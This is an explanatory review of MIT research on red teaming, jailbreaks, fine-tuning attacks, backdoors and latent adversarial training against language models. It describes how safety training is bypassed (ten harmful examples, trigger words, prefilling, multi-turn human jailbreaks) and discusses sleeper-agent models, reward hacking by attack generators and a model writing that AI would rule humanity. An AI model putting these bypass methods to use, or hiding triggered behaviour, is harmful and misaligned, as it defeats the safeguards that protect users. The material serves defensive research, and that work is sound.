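# Red teaming, latent adversarial training and robust unlearning at MIT's Algorithmic Alignment Group

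## Why safety training can leave harmful abilities in place

Developers build a large language model in two stages. During pretraining, a neural network learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, most of it from the web, and picks up a wide range of knowledge and skills, some of them dangerous. Safety training then teaches the model to refuse harmful requests. It works well on the kinds of requests its developers had in mind, but it often fails on other inputs. Red teams have repeatedly got bomb-making instructions out of models trained to refuse such requests. A series of papers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) deals with why this happens and what developers could do about it.

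The papers come from Associate Professor Dylan Hadfield-Menell's Algorithmic Alignment Group at MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. Stephen Casper, now an assistant professor at the Harvard Kennedy School, led most of them as a doctoral student. Scholars in MATS, a training programme that pairs newcomers to AI safety research with mentors, did much of the work on two of the four main papers. Casper, Lin and colleagues published *Explore, Establish, Exploit*, on red teaming, in June 2023. Three more followed in 2024: *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, by Lynch, Guo and colleagues, in February; *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, by Casper, Schulze and colleagues, in March; and *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, by Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, in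 July.

### Terms

Most safety training is fine-tuning, which means further training an already trained model on a smaller, chosen dataset. Meta fine-tuned its Llama 2 text predictor into a chat assistant using example dialogues and people's ratings of the model's answers.

Red teaming means searching for inputs that make a model behave badly, so that developers can fix the fault. In 2022, Ethan Perez and others used reinforcement learning to find prompts that made a language model give toxic replies. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a safety-trained model to do what its training taught it to refuse. A model that refuses a request in English may comply when the request is in a language with few speakers online, or when the key word is drawn in ASCII art.

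A backdoor is a hidden behaviour, planted during training, that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, planted one in OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, using three extra words as the trigger. The model gave seriously harmful answers to 4.2% of their test requests without the trigger and 63.3% with it, so an auditor who did not know the three words would have seen a fairly safe model.

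Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge or abilities and keeps the rest. In 2023, for example, Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich made the "Who's Harry Potter" model by fine-tuning Llama 2 to remove its knowledge of the Harry Potter books.

### Failures that developers find and failures that they don't

No developer can test every input. A vocabulary of 32,000 word pieces allows about 10⁹⁰ possible prompts of twenty pieces, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Real prompts can be many thousands of pieces long. Red teams therefore have to search where experience suggests they will find harmful behavior. Any they miss stays in the model, where a user or an attacker may later find it.

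In *Generalized Adversarial Training and Testing*, a July 2024 talk, Casper described this problem as a gap between the failures developers identify and the ones they don't foresee. His two aims were to shrink the gap and to get some idea of its size. One of his examples was Cygnet, a model that Gray Swan AI had just released and that he rated as state of the art in robustness. Within about a day, red teamers used very simple prompts to get instructions for Molotov cocktails from it. The March 2024 paper by Casper and colleagues lists other failures that developers may not foresee: backdoors, new kinds of attack, and "black swans", anomalies so rare that testing is unlikely to find them.

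Red teaming and defences have both improved since. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) records universal jailbreaks (techniques that work across many categories of harmful request) in every system the institute had tested, though for some models its experts needed more and more time to find one. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) reports that training against attacks improved that year, but that skilled attackers still got past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts.

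By July 2026 the best models were much harder to break. The research organisation FAR.AI tested four of them under identical conditions for *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) and estimated what an attacker would have to spend on a reliable jailbreak for chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted every attack in the test, with no universal jailbreak below an estimated $14,000. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both broke, and the estimated cost of a jailbreak differed more than a hundredfold across the four models. These results show real progress on the first of Casper's aims but are weaker evidence of progress on the second, because a clean result covers only the attacks that the testers thought to run.

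Casper borrowed an idea from safety engineering to estimate harmful abilities that nobody has found. Engineers may design a building to bear five times the heaviest load it should ever carry. Similarly, a language model would be tested under stresses that no ordinary user can apply, such as small changes to its weights or to its latent activations, the numbers the network computes between input and output. The analogy is imperfect because loads fall on a single scale, so a beam that holds five tonnes will also hold one. A small change to a model's weights and an odd prompt may not be comparable in this way, so experiments are needed to find out whether resistance to one predicts resistance to the other. Casper and others took up this question in 2025.

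### Evidence that fine-tuning is shallow

Several experiments from 2023 suggested that safety training mostly doesn't remove harmful abilities altogether. If so, gaps in testing matter more, because an untested prompt could still bring those abilities out.

In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) studied models small enough to examine in detail. In one experiment, they pretrained a small transformer (the network design behind today's language models) to count how often certain letters occur in a string, then fine-tuned it to count only the letter b. In part of the fine-tuning data, b always occurred exactly once more than a, so an easy way to get the right answer was to keep counting a and add one. The model did roughly this when it had hardly seen the b task in pretraining. Jain and colleagues call the added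 step a "wrapper". If *f* is the old ability, the fine-tuned model computes *g*(*f*(*x*)), where *g* is a small transformation and *f* is still present.

After fine-tuning with a small learning rate (small adjustments to the weights at each step), deleting 5 to 15 neurons restored the ability to count the letter "a", while performance on the new task fell. A simple linear readout of the middle layers could still recover the old count. Retraining on the original task also revived the ability, usually within 100 to 1,000 steps. In the least favourable case it took about 3,000 steps, a fairly modest reduction from the 4,500 needed by a comparison model that had never learned the task. Gentle fine-tuning tends to produce only a wrapper around the old ability, but larger learning rates sometimes changed the underlying computation.

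A second experiment, with models that write short children's stories, came a little closer to safety training than the letter-counting one. Jain and colleagues fine-tuned the models to stop writing plot twists, then trained them to write twists again. In one of these runs, 12% of the model's stories had a twist at the start of retraining, 56% after 30 steps and 69% after 300. A control model that had never seen twists in pretraining also started at 12%, but reached only 31% and 44% at the same points. Any model can learn a new skill with enough training, so it is the first model's faster learning that shows its old ability had survived.

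Qi and colleagues showed the same weakness in commercial models. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful question-and-answer pairs, for less than 20 cents, and tested it on 330 other requests from eleven categories of prohibited use. GPT-4, acting as judge, gave the worst possible harmfulness score to 1.8% of the answers before the fine-tuning and 88.8% after it. Five updates to the weights raised the figure for Llama-2-7b-Chat from 0.3% to 50%. The experiment had no control like the one Jain and colleagues used, but it hardly needs one, because ten examples can't contain the knowledge needed to answer 330 different requests. Most of it must have been in the model already. Fine-tuning on harmless data also raised the share of answers with the worst score, from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo after one pass through Alpaca, a common set of ordinary instructions and answers.

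Newer models behave in much the same way. In *RefusalGuard* (2026), ten harmful examples were again enough to make refusals collapse. Attacks on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct then succeeded 72 to 79% of the time, depending on the benchmark, and a larger Qwen model with 14 billion parameters was no more resistant.

The broadest test is *TamperBench* (2026), by Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, including Casper. It applied nine kinds of tampering to 21 models with public weights, all of 8 billion parameters or fewer, and tried 40 settings for each pairing of model and attack. An attack counted only if the model stayed useful, losing no more than 10% of its score on a general knowledge and reasoning exam. The paper measured harm with StrongREJECT, which rates from 0 to 1 how fully and convincingly a model complies with harmful requests. The worst attack on each model pushed its score above 0.74, even for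 the five models with special defences, one of which was the MIT group's latent adversarial training.

If safety training leaves a harmful ability in place, one alternative is to prevent the model from acquiring it. Qi and colleagues listed stricter selection of pretraining data as a possible remedy. They warned that it is expensive and can't rule out jailbreaks, since a model may still generalise to harmful behaviour from mostly suitable text, though the harm might be smaller. The plot-twist experiment gives the idea some support, because the model that lacked the ability was slower to acquire it.

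Fine-tuning attacks require access to a model's weights, or at least to a service that fine-tunes the model on a customer's data. Recovering an ability with ten examples proves that the model still has it, but not that a prompt can elicit it. Jailbreaks show that prompts often can, but this evidence doesn't establish how often they can for a given model, which is the size of Casper's gap.

### Adversarial training and its limits

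The standard way to act on a failure, once somebody has found it, is adversarial training: training a model on inputs altered to make it fail, so that it learns to behave well on them. It has a compact mathematical form:

$$\min_{\theta} \sum_i \max_{\|\delta_i\| \le \epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x_i + \delta_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here *x*ᵢ is a training input, such as a photograph, and *y*ᵢ is the correct output for it. The model is *f*, with weights θ. The adversary alters the input by δᵢ, whose size ‖δᵢ‖ (for instance, the largest change to any single pixel) can be at most the perturbation bound ε. The loss *L* is a number that grows as the model's output gets further from the correct one. For each example, the adversary chooses the permitted alteration that makes the loss as large as possible (the max), and training adjusts the weights to make the total loss on the altered inputs as small as possible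 (the min).

Nobody can solve this exactly for a large network, so in practice training alternates between the two problems. The inner step holds the weights fixed and looks for a bad δ. The usual method is projected gradient descent, which Casper and colleagues credit to Aleksander Madry and others in 2017. It starts with a small or zero alteration and computes the gradient, which gives the direction of change that would raise the loss fastest. It moves δ a short way in that direction. If δ is now larger than ε, the method pulls it back to the nearest permitted point, and this is the "projection". Where size means ordinary length and ε is 1, a δ that has grown to 1.25 shrinks by a factor of 0.8. Then the cycle repeats, typically several times. (The name says descent, but the adversary is climbing: it descends on the negative of the loss.)

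The outer step holds the altered inputs fixed and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss on them. The adversary then starts again on new examples, against the updated model.

Developers can't change a word by one per cent, as they can a pixel. Instead, they either search for strings of text that make the model fail, which is slow, or alter the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside the network.

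Adversarial training gives narrow protection because the maximum in its formula covers only alterations of size ε or less around the training inputs. A network can reach a low loss on those inputs and remain as vulnerable as before to a rotated image, a role-play prompt or a backdoor trigger, since the inner step never produces them. Even within the bound, the inner step doesn't reliably find the worst case, because it follows the slope from its starting point. A model can also do well in training by memorising what the attacks look like instead of learning what makes an answer harmful.

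Adversarial training can also make problems worse. Casper and colleagues trained ResNet-50, an image classifier, against small pixel changes and then tested it with 18 other kinds of attack. In most runs, most saved versions were less robust to these attacks than the network had been at the start. Some did improve, and Max Kaufmann and others, who devised the attacks, had earlier found that such training could help. In language models, adversarial training has similarly strengthened a "sleeper agent" backdoor that it was meant to remove.

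The MIT papers address different parts of this problem. *Explore, Establish, Exploit* covers how to find failures when the red team has only a vague idea of what they would look like and no automatic test for them. The March and July 2024 papers keep the min-max setup of adversarial training but let the adversary alter the model's latent activations instead of its input, in the hope of training against failures nobody has an example of. *Eight Methods* and the 2025 follow-up examine how a developer can check whether knowledge has been removed from a model or has only stopped showing up in its answers.

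## Red teaming without a ready-made test for failure

Automated red teaming needs a way to score its attempts, usually a classifier, which is a model trained to sort text into categories such as toxic and harmless. In *Explore, Establish, Exploit*, Casper, Lin and colleagues point out that red teaming adds little if the developer already has a good classifier for bad output, because the developer can use the same classifier to clean the training data or block bad answers before anyone sees them. Red teaming is more useful when the team starts with only a vague idea of failure, such as "the model says false things", and has no program that recognises it.

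This somewhat understates the value of red teaming with an existing classifier. In *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, from another MIT lab, Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024) note that a filter may force a model to generate several answers before one passes, which takes more compute, and that sometimes none will pass. They would rather find the bad prompts before release and train the model not to fail on them. But Casper, Lin and colleagues also object that ready-made classifiers reflect someone else's idea of failure, learned from text that the target model didn't generate, and they were able to test this objection.

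### The three steps

In the Explore step, the red team samples a large number of outputs from the target model. Many are similar, so labelling a random selection would waste effort on the common kinds. Instead, the team computes one embedding for each whole output, so that similar texts lie close together, and groups the embeddings with K-means clustering. K-means places K centre points, assigns each text to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its texts, and repeats until the groups stop changing. The team then draws evenly from the groups to give rare kinds of output the same weight as common ones.

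In the Establish step, people read the selected outputs, choose labels that fit them and label the data. The team then trains an ensemble of five classifiers on the labeled data. Casper, Lin and colleagues leave the choice of labels until this point because people often work out what they object to only after seeing how a model behaves.

The Exploit step uses reinforcement learning to train a second language model, the prompt generator. It writes a prompt, the target model continues it, and the classifiers score the result. Training then makes high-scoring prompts more likely. The reward is the classifiers' confidence that the output is harmful, plus a term for diversity. That term is based on the cosine distance between prompts in the same batch:

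$$d(a, b) = 1 - \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

where *a* and *b* are the embeddings of two prompts. Identical prompts have a distance of 0, so a generator that keeps repeating itself earns nothing from this term.

Casper, Lin and colleagues first tried the method on GPT-2-xl, a small OpenAI model from 2019, with toxic text as the failure. They sampled 80,000 sentences for the Explore step. The classifiers rated under 1% of the model's ordinary output as toxic, compared with 31% of its responses to the generated prompts. Without the diversity term, the generator settled on a very narrow set of prompts, a problem called mode collapse. These prompts were strings of a few repeated words, and the classifiers rated 0% of the completions as toxic. Classifiers for toxic text were already common in 2023, so this experiment shows that the steps work together but doesn't test the case for starting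 without a classifier.

### CommonClaim

In the main experiment, the team looked for false statements from GPT-3 (text-davinci-002). Contract workers labelled 20,000 of its sentences, with two workers per sentence, and the team published the result as a dataset named CommonClaim. The workers judged whether a typical adult would find each sentence accurate. CommonClaim therefore counts the popular misconception that camels store water in their humps as true.

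Earlier datasets of claims generally had two labels, true and false. Much of what GPT-3 wrote fitted neither because it was opinion, was vague, or referred to something outside the sentence ("Customers enjoy the new system"), so the team added "neither" as a third label. The two workers chose the same label for 60.5% of sentences. For 27.7%, one chose "neither" and the other chose true or false, and the team used the true or false label. For the remaining 11.7%, one worker said true and the other said false, and the team recorded these as "neither". The final split was 60% true, 22% false and 18% neither. These true/false disagreements therefore make up about two thirds of the "neither" group, which may be why the classifiers recognised only 19% of that group in data they weren't trained on.

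The classifiers labelled 30% of GPT-3's ordinary sentences as false, compared with 74% of its completions after the Exploit step. The prompts behind these completions were mostly about Republicans, Democrats, Russia and Barack Obama, and the completions read like political misinformation.

The team repeated the Exploit step with other classifiers in two control experiments. In the first, it trained the classifiers on CREAK, an existing dataset of about 11,500 claims labelled true or false. In the second, it trained them on the CommonClaim sentences, with labels from ChatGPT instead of people.

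| Source of the classifiers' labels | Falsehoods recognised in held-out data | Ordinary output classified as false | Output after Exploit classified as false | What the prompts brought out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (CommonClaim) | 44% | 30% | 74% | Political text resembling misinformation |
| CREAK | 75% | 61% | 95% | Toxic and violent text, no tendency to be false |
| ChatGPT | 63% | 17% | 76% | Toxic text or code-like nonsense, no tendency to be false |

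In both controls, the generator had found text that the classifiers wrongly labeled as false. This is reward hacking, which means raising a score without doing what the score is supposed to measure.

### How much the 74% shows

The controls also cast doubt on the main result. In the control that used ChatGPT's labels, the classifiers gave a score of 76%, slightly above the main experiment's 74%, even though most of the output made no false claims. A high score from the classifiers that supplied the reward is therefore poor evidence of success. The evidence that the main experiment worked better than its controls comes from the team's own reading of examples, and many of the published completions are too garbled to make a definite claim.

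The classifiers with human labels were also inaccurate. They recognised only 44% of the common-knowledge falsehoods in held-out data. People had labelled 22% of all the sentences false, so at that rate the classifiers would have correctly flagged about 10% of the sentences, yet they flagged 30%. On these figures, roughly two in three of the sentences they called false had some other label. (The real proportion was probably somewhat better, since the 30% appears to include sentences from their training data.)

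Casper, Lin and colleagues reply that the classifiers' accuracy isn't important here as long as they provide a suitable reward signal. Their controls partly support this. The classifiers trained on human labels were the worst of the three at recognising falsehoods in their own held-out data, yet they led the generator to the most relevant output. But this only supports using the classifiers to guide the search. To measure what the search had found, the team needed people to label a sample of the new completions.

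The political theme also has two possible explanations. Among the training sentences labelled false, none mentioned Republicans, and only one mentioned Democrats, one Obama, and one politics in Russia. Casper, Lin and colleagues take this as a sign that the classifiers had generalised and learned that GPT-3's political completions were often false. The classifiers may instead have been unreliable on a subject they had hardly seen, and the generator may have exploited this.

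The paper's conclusion that human labels were key rests on an uneven comparison. The workers had several pages of definitions and examples and had passed a six-question test, while ChatGPT got a single question about each sentence. ChatGPT matched the final human label 54% of the time, not far below the 60.5% rate at which the two workers agreed with each other. A fairer test might have given a different result even in 2023, and this one is weak evidence about current models.

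Casper, Lin and colleagues acknowledge other limits. The prompts were clumsy, and the diversity term greatly reduced mode collapse but left some. Without the term, 61 of 100 sampled GPT-3 prompts were identical. The method also takes a lot of manual screening. In both experiments the team had chosen the type of failure in advance, so neither tested whether the method finds failures that nobody foresaw. They leave that test to future work.

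CommonClaim was later reused in research on whether a model's internal activations reveal if a statement is true. According to *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025), Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark cut it down to 4,450 statements labelled true or false, dropping the "neither" label that the original team had found necessary.

### Who decides what counts as failure now

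Most red teams still skip the Establish step. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that only five developed their own definition of harm, while 23 gave none. Most of the others took a definition from earlier work or left it to the judging model. The choice affects results. When Wan and colleagues ran eight common evaluators on identical outputs from two Llama models, the measured success rate of the same attack ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. Based on one annotator's labels, it was 4.2% for one model and 5.0% for the other.

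When researchers build their own measure, language models now do most of the labelling. In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) had a language model write a long list of attack goals, each with a yes-or-no question for judging success.

*Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character* (Rahn, Qi and colleagues, 2026) is a more ambitious successor from the Anthropic Fellows Program. It starts from a written list of 12 principles, such as that the assistant should not encourage illegal behaviour. For each principle, a language model compares pairs of exchanges and picks the worse violation, and the team trains a reward model on these choices. The team then searches for categories of query, such as "queries in Chinese about family roles", instead of single prompts. One model proposes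 categories, and another, trained on 1.4 million real user queries, writes examples of each. A filter gives the lowest score to any query that openly asks for bad behaviour.

Rahn and colleagues search in two ways. One uses reinforcement learning to train the model that proposes categories. The other keeps a pool of the worst exchanges, asks a strong language model what the queries have in common, tries variations on that common feature and updates the pool. Both methods leave the model that writes the queries fixed, so the queries still look like things people ask, unlike the clumsy prompts of 2023. The failures are also easier to recognise. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote about its childhood in China when asked for an essay about the Spring Festival. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote that AI would come to rule humanity when asked in Chinese for a long-range technology timeline.

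With 102,400 queries to Llama, the best categories from the two searches scored 11.7 and 10.9 for advocating AI supremacy, against 2.87 for the best category from random sampling. The units are arbitrary, and the scores come from the reward model whose output the searches were designed to maximise, so they have the same circularity as the 74% figure. The readable examples make wholesale reward hacking unlikely, but the scores don't show how often a person would judge the violations to be real.

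NVIDIA researchers dealt with the circularity more directly. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) had a large language model write a scoring rubric for each attack goal, and a judge model used the rubrics to reward a smaller attacker model. They then tested the attacker on goals it had not seen in training, using detectors that had played no part in the reward. It succeeded 29.35% of the time, compared with 20.87% for the same model without the training. On the training goals, with a language model judging by the rubrics, it scored 85%. Because the goals differ, the judge can't explain the whole gap, but the lower figure is more trustworthy. In earlier trials, the researchers had rewarded the attacker with a single fixed detector, and saw more reward hacking and simpler attacks.

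### Keeping attacks varied

Mode collapse has been harder to eliminate. Hong and colleagues compared the MIT group's diversity term with their own reward, which measures how much each new prompt differs from every prompt the generator has written so far in training. Their reward produced more varied attacks. However, they describe the MIT group's term as rewarding variety in the target model's responses, while the 2023 paper applies it to the prompts, so they may not have tested quite the same term.

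An attacker's prompts still become less varied in training when it has no reward for variety. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, trained an attacker and a defender against each other and rewarded the attacker only for success. In all three runs, the spread of the attacker's prompts for a given goal fell to 61 to 63% of its original level. The attacker's success rate against the original defender rose by 58 to 81 percentage points, so measuring success alone would have missed the loss of variety.

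Adding a diversity reward is also unreliable. It helped in some of Padmakumar and colleagues' runs, but it made training unstable and caused other runs to collapse. *Stable-GFlowNet* (2026) instead changes the objective, training the attacker to produce each prompt with a probability proportional to its reward. Two attacks with the same reward should then appear equally often, whereas an attacker trained to maximise reward can end up producing only one of them.

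A varied list of failures may still contain many false alarms. In the Google DeepMind paper *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested AI systems that look for patterns in another model's behaviour and found that 40 to 95% of the reported patterns were false, depending on the method. Reserving half of the queries for a statistical test of each pattern on fresh outputs reduced the rate to around 10%, but lost about a third of the true discoveries. They then developed a more flexible procedure that recovers some of the lost discoveries. Testing on fresh outputs would not have fixed the ChatGPT-label control, though, because its classifiers would still have labelled nonsense as false.

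## Training against changes to a model's internal activations

Red teaming gives developers examples to train on, but only of failures the red team could trigger. Latent adversarial training (LAT) is meant to remove the need for a triggering input by having the adversary alter the model's latent activations.

### Where the idea came from

*Regularizing Deep Networks Using Efficient Layerwise Adversarial Training* (Sankaranarayanan, Jain and colleagues, 2017) used an early version of this method in computer vision. It altered the intermediate activations of image classifiers during training, mainly to make the classifiers more accurate on new images, though they also became more resistant to attacks. Reusing gradients from the previous batch saved computation. In a small test network, the method raised accuracy on ordinary images from 39.5% to 43.3%, while adversarial training on the inputs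 raised it to 40.5%.

AI safety researchers arrived at a similar technique for a different reason. They worried that a model might behave well in training and misbehave once it detects that training is over. Evan Hubinger's *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019) gives an example from Paul Christiano, in which a model misbehaves only when its input contains the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has factored. No adversary can write that input during training, but somebody may publish the factors after the model's release. Christiano proposed making the adversary's task easier by letting it describe a situation in which the model misbehaves ("the input contains the factors") instead of producing an actual example.

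Jermyn's *Latent Adversarial Training* (2022) proposed a concrete way to do this in a neural network. If the model contains something like a switch that turns on when it sees the factors, an adversary with access to the activations can turn the switch on without factoring anything. The adversary needs limits, because one that can rewrite the last layer can force any output, and training against it achieves nothing. Jermyn also thought the method would come too late for a model that had already learned to deceive robustly, since its internals might by then be too obscure to attack.

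### How it works

Casper and colleagues split the model into two functions. The first, *f*, turns the input *x* into latent activations, and the second, *g*, turns those activations into the output. Untargeted LAT then has this objective:

$$\min_{\theta} \sum_i \max_{\|\delta_i\| \le \epsilon} L\big(g(f(x_i) + \delta_i),\, y_i\big)$$

This is the formula for ordinary adversarial training, except that δᵢ is added to *f*(*x*ᵢ) instead of *x*ᵢ. "Untargeted" means that the adversary pushes the model away from the correct output *y*ᵢ without aiming at any particular wrong output.

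For example, suppose *f* turns some input into the latents (1, 0), and *g* multiplies them by the weights (2, −1) and adds the results. The output is correct if this sum, the margin, is positive. Here the margin is 2 × 1 + (−1) × 0 = 2. With ε = 0.5, the adversary lowers the margin most by moving the latents in the direction opposite to the weight vector, to about (0.55, 0.22). The margin falls by ε times the length of the weight vector, which is 0.5 × √5, or about 1.12, leaving about 0.88. Training then adjusts the model to raise this worst-case margin. Changing the second weight from −1 to 0, for instance, would raise it to 1 and leave the margin without an attack at 2.

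Suppose the second latent detects a backdoor trigger and so is 0 on every input in the training data. Ordinary training would not change the −1 weight, because a weight multiplied by 0 has no effect on the output. The adversary makes the latent nonzero, so training weakens the connection even though nobody has seen the trigger. Casper and colleagues hypothesize that failures that are hard to cause by changing the input may be easier to cause by changing the latents in this way.

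The example is linear, which makes the adversary's job easy. A real network may ignore a latent until it passes some threshold, and an adversary with a small ε may never be able to push it that far. A commenter on Jermyn's post argued that if the switch in the RSA-2048 model needs a large change, finding a combination of small changes that flips it might be as hard as factoring the number. Another asked whether training would make the model's internals harder to attack without making the model safer. Jermyn accepted that there would be some pressure in that direction.

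Casper and colleagues assume an attacker who can't alter the model's activations directly. They alter the activations only during training, as a substitute for inputs that nobody thought of. The substitute is imperfect because some of the altered activations can't arise from any real input. To reduce this problem, the team kept each altered activation within the range found in the unaltered batch.

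### Results without a target

Casper and colleagues tested LAT on image classification, text classification and text generation. Each time, they fine-tuned a model on poisoned data to plant backdoors, then fine-tuned it again on data without the triggers, using LAT, ordinary adversarial training (AT) or, as a control, random changes to the latents. They ran each method with several values of ε and saved the model at several points, then plotted performance on clean data against robustness. The area under the curve through the best of these models measures how good each method's trade-off is.

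LAT did best on images. It increased this area by 68% more than AT did, both for 18 kinds of attack that neither method had trained on and for backdoors triggered by a small patch in the picture. For backdoors triggered by natural features of a photograph, its advantage was only 1.5%.

The advantage was also small in text classification, where the model had to flag descriptions of people being injured. It was 1.1% for attacks written by people and 1.0% for backdoors. The result may be weaker partly because AT and LAT were more alike for text than for images. For images, AT altered pixels and LAT altered activations in a layer near the end of the network. For text, AT altered the word embeddings, which are a kind of latent activation, and LAT altered activations in the third of 24 layers.

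Results on text generation were mixed. The team trained Llama-2-7b-chat on 10,000 desirable and 10,000 undesirable examples, which included eight keyword backdoors, and then on desirable examples only. On BeaverTails, a dataset of answers labelled harmless or harmful, LAT was better at making the model forget harmful text, but AT was better at removing the backdoors. On a dataset of conversations from Anthropic, LAT was better at removing the same backdoors. The team couldn't use that dataset to compare how well the methods made the model forget, because its good and bad answers were too similar.

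In some of the text-generation runs, the second round of training strengthened a backdoor. This happened with LAT, AT and random changes, depending on the settings and on when training stopped. A developer who didn't know about the backdoor would have no sign that the training had strengthened it.

Casper and colleagues also found LAT less predictable than AT and harder to set up. Results depend on which layer the adversary alters, and there is no principled way to choose ε. They tried several layers and picked one that gave good results on both clean data and robustness tests. Developers using LAT against unforeseen failures can't test for those failures in advance, so they have to choose the layer using some other test and hope the choice carries over.

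### Aiming at a known kind of harm

Sheshadri and colleagues gave the adversary a target. Each training example contains a harmful request *x*, a harmless answer *y* (a refusal) and a harmful answer *ỹ*. The adversary looks for the change that makes the harmful answer most likely:

$$\min_{\|\delta_i\| \le \epsilon} L\big(g(f(x_i) + \delta_i),\, \tilde{y}_i\big)$$

Training then adjusts the weights so that the model gives the refusal even with this change in place. In the jailbreak experiments, the adversary also makes the refusal less likely, and training also makes the harmful answer less likely. Because the adversary and the training step use different answers, the adversary alters activations only at the prompt's token positions. It alters them at four layers spread through the network, each with its own ε.

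A model trained only on this could do well by refusing everything, so the team added harmless conversations with the adversary switched off. For Llama-3-8B, they penalised differences between its predictions on those conversations and the original model's.

The table gives the main results for Llama-3-8B. The last two rows show whether the training had side effects. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam across many academic subjects, and compliance is the share of harmless requests that the model answers.

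| Measure | Original model | Refusal training | Refusal training with LAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success of prefilling (the attacker supplies the start of the answer) | 0.488 | 0.135 | 0.068 |
| Success of PAIR (another language model rewrites the prompt) | 0.089 | 0.143 | 0.033 |
| Success of GCG (an algorithm searches for text that breaks the model) | 0.197 | 0.039 | 0.009 |
| MMLU | 0.638 | 0.639 | 0.613 |
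| Compliance | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.998 |

The results in the last column can't all be attributed to LAT, because those models also had adversarial training on their embeddings. The paper has no Llama-3 model with embedding training but without LAT, though it does have one for Llama-2-7B. In that model, refusal training plus embedding training cut the success rate of prefilling attacks from 0.277 to 0.043 before the team added LAT, which left little room for LAT to improve the result.

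An untargeted version for Llama-3 did about as well as the targeted one under some attacks and much worse under others, which suggests that the examples of harmful answers matter. The reported attack success rates may be too high, because the team checked the automatic grader by hand and estimated that, in some cases, most of the attacks it marked as successful were false alarms. The team also broke the Llama-3 model with hand-written prompts.

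LAT's clearest advantage is that it needs less computation. The team compared it with R2D2, a form of adversarial training that searches for attack text throughout training. On Llama-2, R2D2 took 6,558 times as much computation as plain refusal training, while the LAT version took 9 times as much. The difference in GPU hours was smaller, about 36-fold. LAT matched or beat R2D2 on all but one measure.

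### Backdoors and the "sleeper agents" claim

Sheshadri and colleagues also tried targeted LAT on five language models that Javier Rando and others had given backdoors. Each model answered harmful requests when the prompt contained a particular keyword. The baseline remedy was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one, using a frozen copy of the original model as a reference. The team ran DPO with and without LAT, giving neither version the keyword.

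A separate reward model scored the answers, with higher scores for safer ones. For one of the backdoors, the score with the keyword present was −12.9 originally, −8.7 after DPO and 2.7 after DPO with LAT. DPO alone raised the scores for three of the other four backdoors, two of them by more than five points, and slightly lowered the fourth. All five scores stayed negative after DPO alone. Adding LAT lowered the MMLU score by less than one percentage point compared with DPO alone.

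LAT didn't fully remove the backdoors, though, because the keywords still lowered the scores. The model that scored 2.7 with its keyword scored 4.3 without it, and in the weakest case the scores were 0.0 with the keyword and 3.9 without it. Training on approximate keywords, which a red team had reconstructed in an earlier competition, helped somewhat, raising the 2.7 to 3.8 and the 0.0 to 0.7.

From these results, Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that LAT is a solution to the "sleeper agent" problem. Hubinger and others had posed it in 2024 with models that behaved harmfully when the prompt indicated that the year was 2024, and that safety training failed to fix. The evidence doesn't support so broad a claim. The team didn't test LAT on those models, and a keyword is a simpler trigger than a date, which a prompt can convey in many ways. (This could help or hurt LAT. A model may represent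 the date more clearly in its latents than it does an arbitrary keyword.)

A more serious difficulty is that the team knew roughly what the backdoors did. The adversary pushed the models toward harmful answers, and the backdoor keywords also triggered harmful answers. If a sleeper agent secretly put security flaws in computer code, an adversary trained on toxic conversations might never elicit that behaviour. Untargeted LAT doesn't require knowing what a backdoor does, but its results on backdoors in text generation were mixed, as described above. All the models also had fewer than 10 billion parameters.

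Researchers have kept working on unknown triggers. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) presents a method for classifiers that finds, for every class, the smallest change to the latents that pushes any clean input into that class. If one class needs an unusual amount of change, the method treats that class as poisoned and fine-tunes the model against the change. The method does not require knowing the bad behaviour in advance, but it assumes that only one class is poisoned, and a text generator has no short list of classes to check. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) trains a language model to drop one known backdoor and then checks whether others weaken too.

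### How the defence held up elsewhere

Human attackers gave the jailbreak defence its hardest test. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024), experienced red teamers at Scale AI attacked four defended models, including the LAT version of Llama-3-8B. They used an ordinary chat window and could converse over several turns. Up to three people tried each of 240 harmful requests, with 30 minutes each. Against the LAT model, they succeeded on 75.4% of the requests, while six automated attacks, counted together, succeeded on 10.0%.

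| Defence | Six automated attacks combined | Human red teamers |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers | 8.3% | 51.7% |
| LAT | 10.0% | 75.4% |
| DeRTa | 68.3% | 87.9% |

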